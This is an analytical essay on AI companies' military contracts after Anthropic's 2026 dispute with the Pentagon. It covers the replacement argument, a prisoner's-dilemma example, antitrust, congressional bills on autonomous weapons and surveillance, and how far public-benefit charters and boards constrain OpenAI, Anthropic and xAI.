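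In June a presidential memo went further and applied to suppliers that had signed. According to Constantin, it required them to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the military depends on. A company that accepts "any lawful use" and hopes to enforce its own limits through the safety stack may therefore be postponing a dispute like Anthropic's until the military already relies on its model.

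## Whether a company's refusal matters if a rival will supply the military

The Pentagon soon found other suppliers after Anthropic's refusal. On 1 May 2026, nine weeks after the deadline, it announced that Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX and the start-up Reflection would deploy their AI on its classified networks. It added Oracle within hours, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). An executive at one of these companies could reasonably have questioned whether a second refusal would achieve anything.

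The argument that it would have achieved nothing has three premises:

1. If one company refuses, a rival will supply the military.
2. The rival's model will do the job about as well and about as soon.
3. The rival will attach no better safeguards.

If all three are true, a refusal changes only who gets the money and who has influence over how the military uses AI.

The argument also assumes that only outcomes matter. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who could take a job researching chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he declines, a more zealous chemist will take the job. Williams thought it mattered that George himself would be doing the work, even if declining made the outcome worse. An engineer who resigns over a military contract may be reasoning the same way. But a company that says its refusal protects the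 public is making a claim about outcomes, so it has to show that at least one of the premises is false.

### Whether a rival steps in

Project Maven supports the first premise. Google let its contract, worth a few million dollars, lapse in 2019. Palantir took over the work, and Anduril also won a Maven contract. In May 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, and a year later it raised the ceiling to about $1.3 billion. Maven might have grown faster with Google's engineers, but their departure didn't stop it.

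Palantir later ran Claude inside Maven, so Anthropic, despite its firm views on autonomous weapons, supplied the programme that Google's staff had rejected. After Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon, Palantir replaced Claude too. Palantir had finished moving its Maven work off Claude months before September 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*.

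Some of the eight companies in the May agreements were there mainly to supply servers, not to replace Anthropic. Curry (2026) reported in *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push* that the Pentagon would get models from SpaceX, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, and infrastructure from Amazon and Microsoft. If Amazon or Microsoft had refused, the Pentagon might have had more trouble replacing them than a model supplier, because few companies are accredited to run classified servers.

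### How long replacement takes

The second premise is less secure. Replacing Claude was as difficult as defence officials had expected. Nine days after the Pentagon's deadline of 1 September, about a tenth of the classified work still ran on Anthropic's models, although the Pentagon had good reason to hurry and several companies were eager to help.

Anthropic had promised to keep Claude available in the meantime, so its refusal imposed switching costs on the Pentagon and its contractors but did not deny them any capability. To deny the military a capability, a company would have to withdraw its model at once, and the administration had reportedly been prepared to use government powers to prevent that.

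A company is also harder to replace when its model is better than its rivals'. The National Security Agency has reportedly used Anthropic's Mythos model despite the Pentagon's exclusion of the company, which suggests that rivals' models were not as good. But Mythos stood out for cyber security, and a slightly weaker model may be adequate for summarising reports or ranking targets.

These obstacles will probably shrink. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) noted that a presidential memorandum in June gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to update their purchasing so they could quickly adopt the best models "from multiple vendors". A customer can drop one model much more easily if it already runs four than if it runs only Claude. Open models weaken the effect of a refusal further. The German broadcaster DW describes Reflection as a maker of powerful open-source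 AI. Once the military has downloaded such a model, the developer can decline to update it but can't take it back.

### Whether the rival is any more careful

Google's contract seems to offer weaker protection than OpenAI's. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI appeared to have a contractual guarantee against certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance, and that Google did not. He added that OpenAI had published less of its contract, so other clauses might undermine the guarantee.

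If suppliers differ this much, a refusal could do harm by passing work from a careful company to a careless one. This is a serious argument for staying, and OpenAI's case for its own deal relies on a similar one. However, Anthropic had been supplying the Pentagon for over a year when the Pentagon forced it out over its two limits. A supplier probably has more influence over things the Pentagon also wants, such as reliability and testing, than over uses it wants to keep open.

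Anthropic's refusal may also have improved the terms of OpenAI's contract. Much of the criticism that led OpenAI to amend the contract compared it with the deal Anthropic had turned down. Without that comparison, OpenAI might well have kept the weaker February text. The dispute also reached Congress. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, attributes the Senate's sudden interest in military AI to unease about the administration's policy changes, and describes the Pentagon's coercion of Anthropic as part of the background. The replacement argument leaves out both effects because it is only about whether the military gets a model.

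### Two companies and some invented numbers

Each company signs because it expects the others to, which makes the first premise partly self-fulfilling. A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen even when none of the companies likes the result.

Companies A and B have equally good models, and the Pentagon has work worth 6 to offer. Each company can sign an "any lawful use" contract or refuse and insist on limits. If only one signs, it gets all the work. If both sign, they split it. If both refuse, the Pentagon accepts the limits and they also split it. Each company counts unrestricted military use as a loss of 2, whoever supplies the model.

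The table gives the result for A. B's position is the same in reverse.

| What the companies do | No penalty | Refusing costs 5 | A binding pact: signing costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both refuse | 3 | −2 | 3 |
| A signs, B refuses | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| A refuses, B signs | −2 | −7 | −2 |
| Both sign | 1 | 1 | −3 |

With no penalty, A does better by signing, whatever B does. If B refuses, A gets 4 by signing and 3 by refusing. If B signs, A gets 1 by signing and loses 2 by refusing. B reasons the same way, so both sign and get 1, although each would get 3 if both refused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each company is right that refusing alone would not prevent unrestricted use, but that use happens only because at least one of them signs.

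A penalty for refusing, such as a supply-chain risk designation, strengthens the reason to sign and can also make companies stop wanting a pact to refuse, even one they could enforce. With a penalty of 5, joint refusal leaves each company at −2, which is worse than if both had signed. The threat is less believable against every supplier at once, though, because the Pentagon still needs a model from one of them. In February 2026, one company was refusing and another, xAI, had already agreed.

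A binding pact has the opposite effect. If it requires a company that signs a military contract to forfeit 4, refusing becomes the better choice whatever the other company does, and both get 3.

On the eve of the Pentagon's deadline, more than 330 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies through fear that one would give in, and that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand". *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’* (Nolan, 2026) also reported that Sam Altman had told OpenAI's staff the company would push for the same limits as Anthropic.

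In the example as it stands, knowing B's position would not help, because A signs even if it is certain that B will refuse. The employees' reasoning works only if the companies care more about avoiding unrestricted use. Suppose each counts unrestricted use as a loss of 4. Then A gets 2 by signing alone and 3 if both refuse, so a believable assurance from B is enough for A to refuse. But a penalty of just 2 for refusing would reduce what A gets from joint refusal to 1, and A would again do better by signing alone.

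OpenAI signed the day after Altman's message. It says its contract protects the same limits, so it would dispute that it abandoned a common position. More than two companies were involved, and one that doesn't mind unrestricted use will sign regardless, leaving its rivals to decide how to respond. xAI may have been such a company, but Grok does not seem to have been a full substitute for Claude, since the Pentagon was still pressing for a deal with OpenAI that week.

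### Attempts at a common limit

OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company and to try to settle with Anthropic. OpenAI had an interest in other companies accepting those terms, because critics could hardly single out its contract if everyone had the same one.

Two months later Google signed terms that appear weaker. Either the Pentagon did not offer Google the same protections or Google did not insist on them. OpenAI had asked only that its terms be available to other companies, which left those companies free to accept weaker ones. OpenAI also said it would join a working group of AI laboratories, cloud providers and officials that the Pentagon planned to convene. The group may be useful for discussing privacy, but suppliers are unlikely to agree there on what to refuse the Pentagon, since the Pentagon is both their customer and the convener.

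The OpenAI and Google employees who backed Anthropic in court could not commit their employers to anything. But they opposed the penalty for refusing, and in the example, removing a penalty can be enough to make cooperation possible again.

An agreement among the companies to refuse military sales might be illegal. US antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint refusal to sell is a classic example. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against a group of Washington lawyers who had jointly refused court-appointed criminal cases until the city raised their pay. AI companies could argue that they wanted safety, not money, but the Court rejected a similar defence in 1978. An engineers' association had defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court would not let competitors justify a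 restraint by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

A pact on military uses would differ from both cases because it would not concern price, and the First Amendment protects some political boycotts. The companies might win, but they would be testing the law against an administration that had just punished one of them for refusing alone. They would be safer announcing similar limits independently, or lobbying Congress together, which antitrust law generally allows.

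### What a statute would change

If Congress forbade the Pentagon to use AI in a particular way, no supplier could win business by permitting it. The prohibition would also narrow existing contracts, even xAI's, without renegotiation, because the banned use would no longer be a "lawful use".

Emil Michael should find a statute easier to accept than a company's usage policy, since his main complaint about Anthropic was that it had put itself in the place of elected lawmakers. But Constantin reported that in September Michael said the Pentagon needed software "in an unconstrained way" and suggested that the free market and talks with industry could deal with any harms. In the two-company example, the market produces the result both companies dislike.

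The table shows three of the bills that Senate Democrats introduced in 2026, along with the text that the Senate Armed Services Committee adopted for the annual defence authorisation act.

| Proposal | Autonomous weapons | Domestic surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Elissa Slotkin's bill, 17 March | Bans firing them to kill without human authorisation | Bans using AI to spy on Americans |
| Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, 2 June | Bans developing offensive, fully autonomous weapons | Bans mass domestic surveillance |
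| Chris Coons and Jack Reed's bill, 8 June | Requires human oversight and a manual override until systems are reliable enough | Bans mass surveillance of people inside the US |
| Senate committee's text, 10 June | Requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", supervision and a means of intervening | Less specific than the other Democratic proposals |

The descriptions of the first two bills come from press releases by Senator Slotkin's office (2026) and Senator Gillibrand's office (*Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill*, 2026), and a press release can make a bill sound stricter than it is. Responsible Statecraft, a foreign policy magazine, quotes Slotkin's bill as barring autonomous killing "without appropriate levels of human judgment", which is the looser standard of Directive 3000.09.

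Gillibrand's bill had no co-sponsors when she announced it, according to Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026), and she planned to offer parts of it as amendments. But the Republican majority accepted a text based largely on Coons and Reed's bill, which Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026) had described shortly before. Slotkin told the news site NOTUS that limits on AI would not have made it into the committee's base text if they were controversial.

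The committee text was acceptable to both parties partly because it gave the Pentagon much of what it wanted. Liang found that it largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technology. Its categorical ban covers only the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The text would also require the Pentagon to record how weapons selected their targets and to collect reports of failures and near misses, which could help investigators after a strike like the one in Minab. But a company that wanted stricter limits would still have to ask for them in its contract, and could lose the work to a rival that didn't.

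The House passed its version on 22 July, largely along party lines, while the Senate was still stalled, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. The House bill leaves more decisions to the Pentagon, giving it a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons. Neither version had become law by 3 December, when the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a procedural step towards combining the defence bill with a stopgap to keep the government open after 11 December. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026), in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*, reported that Thune considered the defence bill ready to pass if it had something to "ride on", but negotiators had not released the final text. If the talks fail, supporters of tighter limits will have a Democratic House to work with from January, though President Trump could still veto a bill.

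### Objections to a statute

A statute is harder to change than a contract, and the military may need to act in ways that Congress did not foresee. Gillibrand's bill partly meets this concern by banning only offensive weapons, which should still allow a system that shoots down a missile 90 seconds away. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress could also keep a law flexible by letting the Pentagon waive parts of it, or by making it expire after a year or two unless renewed.

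A waiver would weaken a common limit less than an exception negotiated with one supplier, because the government would be setting the rule aside for everyone and no company would gain by agreeing first. Congress could also track how often waivers were used. Last year's defence act already requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days when it waives Directive 3000.09. An expiry date is riskier than a waiver because companies would know when the ban might end, and a supplier bidding for a long contract could offer to permit the use from that day.

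Congress would also have to define what it was banning. Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that there is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. If the definition is vague, the Pentagon's lawyers will decide which systems it covers, and a company that reads the ban strictly will again lose work to one that reads it loosely.

Foreign competition is a weak objection to a company's refusal when the customer is the US military. The Pentagon will not replace an American supplier with a Chinese one, since Congress has banned the government from using certain foreign AI products, including DeepSeek's. The objection is stronger when armed forces are competing with each other. The Chinese researchers who built a military tool on Meta's Llama did not need an American company's permission, and an American law would not restrain them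 either. If autonomous weapons give China an advantage, the argument that someone else will build them anyway applies to governments as well as companies, and no legislature can bind every government. This is a reason to be careful about banning defensive weapons, but it doesn't justify surveillance of Americans, because tracking them gives the Pentagon no military advantage over China.

A ban on what the Pentagon may do would also leave American companies free to sell the same uses to allied governments. The EU's AI Act would not restrict those uses, because it exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. As Constantin noted, a European laboratory that refused its own government could therefore rely only on its contract.

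## Whether charters and public-benefit status bind a company on military work

As long as Congress leaves most questions about military AI to the Pentagon, a company's founding documents are the closest thing it has to a rule above its own usage policy. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must by law weigh a stated public benefit against shareholders' returns. OpenAI also has a Charter, a statement of principles from 2018. Neither the Charter nor either company's stated purpose mentions military use. In February 2026 OpenAI signed a Pentagon contract and Anthropic refused one, and each could cite its stated purpose to defend its decision, though the two purposes are almost identical.

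### OpenAI's promise of 2018

In its Charter, OpenAI promises to use its influence over artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the benefit of all. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It also promises to avoid enabling uses of AI or AGI that would "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power", and adds, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty, such as a trustee's, is a duty to put someone else's interests first.

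OpenAI's promise covers AI as well as AGI, so it seems to apply to the models the company sells today. It also covers "enabling", so OpenAI could not excuse itself by pointing out that an officer chose the target.

Other words narrow the promise. It covers harm to humanity rather than to individual people. A strike that kills forty soldiers harms them and their families, but OpenAI could argue that humanity is no worse off, or is better off if the strike shortens a war. "Unduly" allows some concentration of power, without a stated limit. The grammar is also ambiguous. OpenAI may have promised to avoid enabling such uses altogether, or only to use its influence over AGI's deployment to avoid them, which would commit it to little until AGI exists.

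The Charter is most useful on domestic surveillance. A model that gave every citizen a loyalty score would give officials a new kind of power over them that most people would call undue. It is almost as easy to judge that using a model to shoot down a missile headed for a city is acceptable. But the Charter is little help when an analyst wants a model to rank forty sites as targets, because the answer depends on who is fighting and why.

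### One text, two conclusions

When OpenAI removed its military ban in January 2024, it cited clarity and cyber security, not the Charter. That October, OpenAI (2024) did appeal to its mission in a statement on national security, calling support for American and allied efforts "essential to our mission of ensuring AI's benefits are widely shared". Sharing benefits widely is a weaker goal than benefiting all of humanity, since allies can share a technology widely among themselves. In a 2025 document on its programme for foreign governments, OpenAI quoted the mission in full, then listed keeping the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America among its guiding principles.

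When OpenAI explained its Pentagon contract in February 2026, it wrote about democracy and the military's need for good tools, but did not mention its Charter or mission. In its national security principles of July 2026, it returned to the Charter's themes without naming the document.

In those principles, OpenAI used the danger of concentrated power to argue both for and against defence work. It expects to work with the United States and its allies because the balance of power may shift against democracy if authoritarian states obtain advanced AI and democracies do not. But it will not support mass domestic surveillance, because putting powerful AI in the hands of "any government" also risks concentrating power.

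Both arguments are fair readings of the 2018 Charter. Someone who mainly fears a Chinese lead in military AI could read it as almost an instruction to sell to the Pentagon, while someone who fears mass surveillance by the American government could read it as a reason to refuse. Both readings serve foreigners badly, although they are most of humanity. OpenAI accepts that its duty extends to them, but it leaves hard choices about force and privacy to governments that answer to their own voters and not to the people in other countries whom their missiles might hit.

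Critics of military work have made little use of the Charter. Heidy Khlaaf and Lucy Suchman objected to the 2024 rewrite on other grounds. Legal advocates and former OpenAI staff quoted the Charter in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, but they were opposing the company's restructuring. They may also have seen that OpenAI could use the same text to answer any complaint about the Pentagon.

OpenAI published new principles in April 2026. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) reported that the company was now less concerned with AGI and more with rolling out its technology broadly. According to an article on index.vn, OpenAI now mostly made suggestions to the whole industry, whereas in 2018 it had written "we commit". OpenAI also wrote that decisions about AI should be democratic and not rest with a few laboratories, which is close to Emil Michael's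 argument that suppliers should not set limits on the military. Not For Private Gain (2026) noted that OpenAI had not withdrawn the Charter, which was still on its website in September.

### What Delaware law asks of directors

Both companies are Delaware corporations. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the specific public benefit named in the company's certificate of incorporation, the founding document it files with the state. The law does not rank these, so a director may give some weight to a person under surveillance but need not give that person more weight than a shareholder.

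Directors meet their duty if their decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". To win on the last point, a plaintiff would have to show that practically no sensible person could have agreed with the board. Owning shares does not by itself make a director conflicted. Without a conflict, a failure to balance normally doesn't count as bad faith or disloyalty, and Delaware companies can excuse their directors from paying damages for most other failings.

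The public cannot sue under the public benefit corporation (PBC) statute. Directors owe no duty to anyone because of that person's interest in the public benefit. The statute therefore contains no equivalent of the primary fiduciary duty to humanity that OpenAI claims to have.

Shareholders can sue over the balancing duty only if they hold, alone or together, at least 2% of the company. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, that was a stake of about $17 billion. At Anthropic's February valuation of $380 billion, it was $7.6 billion. If the company is listed on a national exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million in shares, whichever is less. When Anthropic listed in November, the stake needed to sue therefore fell from billions of dollars to at most $2 million, which a religious order's pension fund or a hedge fund could easily afford.

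Such investors could use that right only against decisions made after they bought their shares, because shareholders who sue on a company's behalf must generally have owned their shares when the company took the action they are challenging. Someone who bought Anthropic shares in November could not sue this way over the February refusal. Investors may also struggle to learn enough to sue, since a PBC must report to its shareholders on its public benefit only every two years and need not publish the report.

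Delaware has also made it easier for a company to drop public-benefit status. The state's 2017 code required the holders of two-thirds of the voting shares to agree (Justia, *Public Benefit Corporations*, 2017), but the legislature removed that requirement in 2020. Under general corporate law, the board now proposes the change and a majority of the voting shares approves it, unless the company's certificate requires a larger vote.

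### Could a shareholder have stopped a Pentagon contract, or forced one?

A shareholder who wanted to stop OpenAI's February contract would have needed the full 2%, because OpenAI's shares were not listed. Few investors hold that much. One is Microsoft, which itself sells OpenAI's software to the military. Another is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, which held 26% after the restructuring and could have used its own powers without going to court.

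The shareholder would then have had to show that the decision was uninformed, conflicted or irrational. OpenAI could easily have answered the last charge, since plenty of sensible people think the US military should have good AI. The speed of the deal would have been a better argument, because the two sides had reportedly not been close to an agreement four days earlier. But a quick decision can still be an informed one, and it isn't publicly known whether the board made this one or left it to management.

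An Anthropic shareholder who wanted to force the company to sign would have had no better chance. Anthropic forecast that the refusal and its consequences put billions of dollars of revenue at risk, and directors must balance shareholders' returns against other interests. But the public benefit stated in Anthropic's filing is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for "the long-term benefit of humanity". Directors could reply that selling Claude for autonomous weapons was irresponsible while the model was unreliable. To rule for them, a judge would only have to accept that a sensible person might agree.

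So the law would almost certainly have let both decisions stand. A suit would be more likely to succeed if a director had a personal stake in the outcome. For example, a director who also ran a defence contractor that stood to profit from the deal would probably lose the protection, because the decision would no longer be disinterested.

### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI's mission had more legal force before October 2025 than it has now. Not For Private Gain pointed out in a follow-up letter that until then a nonprofit managed the whole business, and all commercial interests were subordinate to the mission and the Charter. Tech Policy Press noted that the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, could sue the nonprofit to make it run the business accordingly. Under this stricter arrangement, OpenAI dropped its military ban, joined Anduril's counter-drone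 project and took its first large Pentagon award, and there is no public sign that the mission slowed any of these decisions.

Investors helped end that arrangement. The $6.6 billion that OpenAI raised in late 2024 would have turned into debt unless the company became a more traditional business with no caps on profits, according to The Fletcher School at Tufts University. The need for capital directly weakened the mechanism that was supposed to protect the company's policies, whether or not it changed the policies themselves.

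The two attorneys general agreed not to object to the restructuring in return for a list of commitments. The terms in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) closely match those in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The nonprofit appoints the PBC's directors, the PBC shares the nonprofit's mission, and OpenAI must publish a progress report at least once a year. None of the terms mentions the military, weapons or surveillance, but two might still apply to a Pentagon contract.

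OpenAI agreed to publish its Charter as the principles the PBC would use to carry out its mission, and a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called this "one of the key concessions that we got". But Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) observed that the Charter's commitment to help a rival close to building AGI safely would have to be in the PBC's certificate to be legally binding, and it isn't there. The same is true of the Charter's promise about harming humanity. An attorney general could perhaps sue over the agreement, in California's case in the San Francisco Superior Court, but would then have to persuade a judge that a particular defence contract harmed humanity.

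The Charter also has less protection from amendment than the mission does. Before the PBC can change its stated mission, the nonprofit must approve in writing and give California's attorney general 21 days' notice. The California agreement has no such procedure for rewriting the Charter.

The more promising term covers "safety and security issues", on which directors may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". This is far stricter than the ordinary balancing duty. If a Pentagon contract counted as a safety and security issue, the directors could not lawfully approve it for the revenue. They could still approve it because they believed it would benefit humanity, so the rule would matter mainly when there was evidence of their motives, such as minutes that gave revenue as a reason for the deal.

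The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment", but it is uncertain whether that covers a military contract. Running a model on a classified network is a deployment in the ordinary sense, and the Pentagon's request for "minimal refusal rates", which OpenAI says it rejected, would have changed how a safeguard worked. But OpenAI could read the phrase about development and deployment as covering only technical dangers, such as a model that escapes its makers' control or helps someone design a biological weapon. Not For Private Gain wrote in September that OpenAI had not publicly described how it interprets the phrase, and asked it to reveal whether the committee had reviewed the Pentagon contract.

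The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested delays to models twice and had caused other delays by asking for more information. If the committee has the right to review military deployments, it could restrain them more than any shareholder could.

Under Delaware law, the attorney general also represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. Someone harmed by a military use of ChatGPT can't enforce the mission, but the attorney general could sue the nonprofit's directors for neglecting it. To bring such a case over military work, an official elected by the voters of one small state would have to challenge a national defence contract, possibly in wartime.

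### Similar purposes, opposite decisions

| Written purpose | Words that bear on military use | Who can enforce it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | Avoid enabling uses that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power" | Perhaps the attorneys general, through their agreements | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's mission | AGI should benefit "all of humanity" | The nonprofit, the attorneys general acting through it, and shareholders with 2% | Directors and shareholders, with the nonprofit's written approval |
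| Anthropic's public benefit | Responsible AI for "the long-term benefit of humanity" | Shareholders with $2 million of shares | Directors and shareholders |
| xAI's former purpose | A "material positive impact on society and the environment" | Nobody since May 2024 | xAI has already dropped it |

In its 2016 and 2017 filings, OpenAI said it aimed to help the world build "safe AI technology" and to be free of any need for financial return (Fortune, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* reports that the company later dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement. Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts professor who studies accountability, told Fortune that it would be hard to hold the boards to account for safety when neither the nonprofit's mission nor the PBC's explicitly mentions it. Dropping the word is a loss, but keeping it would not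 have settled much about the Pentagon deal, since OpenAI argues that the deal is safe. Anthropic's term "responsible" is no more precise.

In *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), Ofer Eldar of Berkeley and Mark Ørberg of Copenhagen Business School say they think the difference between Anthropic and OpenAI lies in the purpose of each company's structure. They describe Anthropic as existing mainly to pursue a social mission, and OpenAI, since its restructuring, as existing mainly to earn income that its nonprofit parent can spend on causes such as curing diseases. OpenAI's directors can therefore present a Pentagon contract as a way to fund those causes, while Anthropic's directors have to defend the contract itself.

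This theory probably describes the incentives. The nonprofit will receive extra shares if OpenAI's value rises at least tenfold within fifteen years, so the body that guards the mission also gains from rapid growth. But the theory doesn't fit the history very well. OpenAI opened its policy to the military almost two years before the restructuring, and it did not mention charitable spending when it defended the February contract. A contract worth a few hundred million dollars also wouldn't produce much surplus for charity at a company losing about $10 billion a quarter. Anthropic was already a mission-centred company when it exempted intelligence agencies from some of its rules in 2024 and put Claude on classified networks.

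xAI's purpose was the vaguest and lasted the shortest time. Elon Musk set the company up in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, and The Decoder reported that state law required it to publish a yearly assessment of its public impact. It ended the status in May 2024, according to state records cited in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. That was the month in which it announced a $6 billion funding round, although nothing public shows that investors asked for the change. Musk's own lawyer was still describing xAI as a benefit corporation in court papers a year later.

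Dropping public-benefit status is unlikely to have affected xAI's military work. The company did so fourteen months before its Pentagon award, and a promise to have a positive impact on society would hardly have prevented it from accepting "all lawful use". The episode is better evidence of how little the status had meant to the company, since its own lawyer went a year without noticing the change.

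### What permission is worth

Sceptics argue that these legal forms allow restraint but never require it. The law firm Akin Gump described them this way from the start, writing in *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* (2013) that the form would "permit" directors to consider social purposes. Ordinary companies already have much of this freedom. Google's parent, Alphabet, is not a PBC, and Google still gave up Project Maven and left the drone contest. Alphabet's directors could have told any unhappy shareholder that the work threatened the company's reputation or its ability to keep staff, and courts seldom second-guess such judgments.

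A PBC's extra permission matters more when the company admits that restraint will cost its shareholders money. In 2010 a Delaware court struck down a takeover defence that the founders of Craigslist, the classified-advertising site, had adopted to protect its culture of community service. The judge held that directors of an ordinary for-profit company could not openly put that goal ahead of shareholder value. Refusing a customer is a more routine decision than blocking a takeover, so an ordinary company's directors would probably be safe if they could offer some business reason. A PBC's directors don't need a business reason, and can refuse a contract even after recording that it is profitable and that they think it is wrong.

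Anthropic's investors came close to testing this in March 2026. For *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*, Mathews (2026) spoke to six of the company's investors and found them divided. Jacques Tohme of the investment firm Amerocap said he "did not agree" with the refusal. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected Anthropic's positions but thought it had to be realistic about adversaries with fewer scruples. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected the company to benefit overall, and said it had done the right thing even if the refusal hurt it. PBC law lets directors act on Hable's view without claiming that the refusal will be profitable.

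But the disagreement was mild. Russell expected little damage because it was "really just one contract", and the contract was worth roughly 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue. Most of the investors with doubts also had far too few shares to sue. A refusal that cost a third of the company's revenue would be a much harder test, because directors would need all the legal protection available.

The largest investors have less need to sue. A PBC's directors may be safe from a suit over refusing military work, but investors have no legal obligation to put in more money afterwards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met Hegseth during the dispute and declined to take Anthropic's side, according to a Semafor report that Mathews cites. Amazon also supplies much of Anthropic's computing. Two other investors, Lightspeed and Iconiq, contacted fellow shareholders to look for a solution.

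## Who can overrule management: boards, trusts and founders' shares

The investors who looked for a way to end Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon could elect only one of the company's directors. They could complain to Dario Amodei, the chief executive, but lacked the votes to replace him.

Advisers can only make recommendations to management, but whoever appoints the directors can also replace them, and directors can dismiss the chief executive. A shareholder with more than half the votes can defeat any proposal from other shareholders. AI companies have granted each of these powers, but there is very little evidence that anyone has used them to stop military work, or that management asked permission before starting it.

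### Advice a company can ignore

Google announced an outside council on AI ethics on 26 March 2019, nine months after it published its weapons pledge. The eight members were supposed to meet four times that year to discuss how to apply the company's principles. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Some critics also objected to a member who ran a drone company. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before its first meeting, so it never advised on a military contract.

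Axon's ethics board lasted longer. Axon sells Tasers and body cameras, mainly to police forces, so its case is closely related to military work but not an example of it. In 2019 the board recommended against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. In May 2022 the board voted 8–4 against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, chief executive Rick Smith announced that Axon would develop such drones to protect schools. Nine of the twelve board members resigned within days, and Axon paused the project.

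The board's vote had not stopped Smith. The resignations may have helped stop him, although the plan was also drawing plenty of other criticism that week. Advisers can embarrass a company by resigning publicly, but they can do this only once, and the company can then choose new ones.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board had far more legal power than any adviser. In November 2023 it controlled the whole business through a nonprofit and had no obligations to investors. On 17 November it dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four days later OpenAI announced his return, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power*).

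Staff and investors reversed the decision without a formal vote. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, and investors pressed for Altman's return. Many employees were also waiting to sell shares in a sale that might have collapsed without him. The board could legally have kept Altman out, but the company might then have lost almost all its staff.

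The quarrel that led to Altman's dismissal was not about military work. An independent review found that the cause was a breakdown in trust rather than safety concerns. OpenAI dropped its military ban seven weeks after Altman returned, but there is no public sign that either the old board or the new one discussed the ban. The old directors were also still in office when OpenAI joined DARPA's cyber security contest in August 2023, which makes it less likely that they had been blocking military work.

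The episode still matters for military policy because any director who considers overruling a popular chief executive now knows that staff may threaten to leave. OpenAI's employees have never made a comparable threat over the Pentagon. Some signed the open letter supporting Anthropic, but there was no mass resignation. In 2023 the employees had a new employer ready to take all of them, and their threat to leave protected the value of their shares. Leaving over a defence contract would have put those shares at risk, and staff were probably much less united on the issue.

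Directors can also make a company friendlier to military work. In June 2024 OpenAI's board appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency (NSA), and put him on its safety committee. OpenAI emphasised his cyber security knowledge. The appointment doesn't prove that the board wanted defence contracts, but a former head of the NSA is unlikely to rule out intelligence work.

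### What the OpenAI Foundation can do

Since October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation has been able to appoint and remove the commercial company's directors. According to Stokel-Walker, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also require changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's safety thresholds. It is uncertain whether that authority covers a military contract.

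OpenAI's management makes the first decision on whether a model is safe enough to release. Under the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, an internal group assesses each model and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or someone he designates decides. The committee can step in, but it would need to know enough about a classified deployment to object to it.

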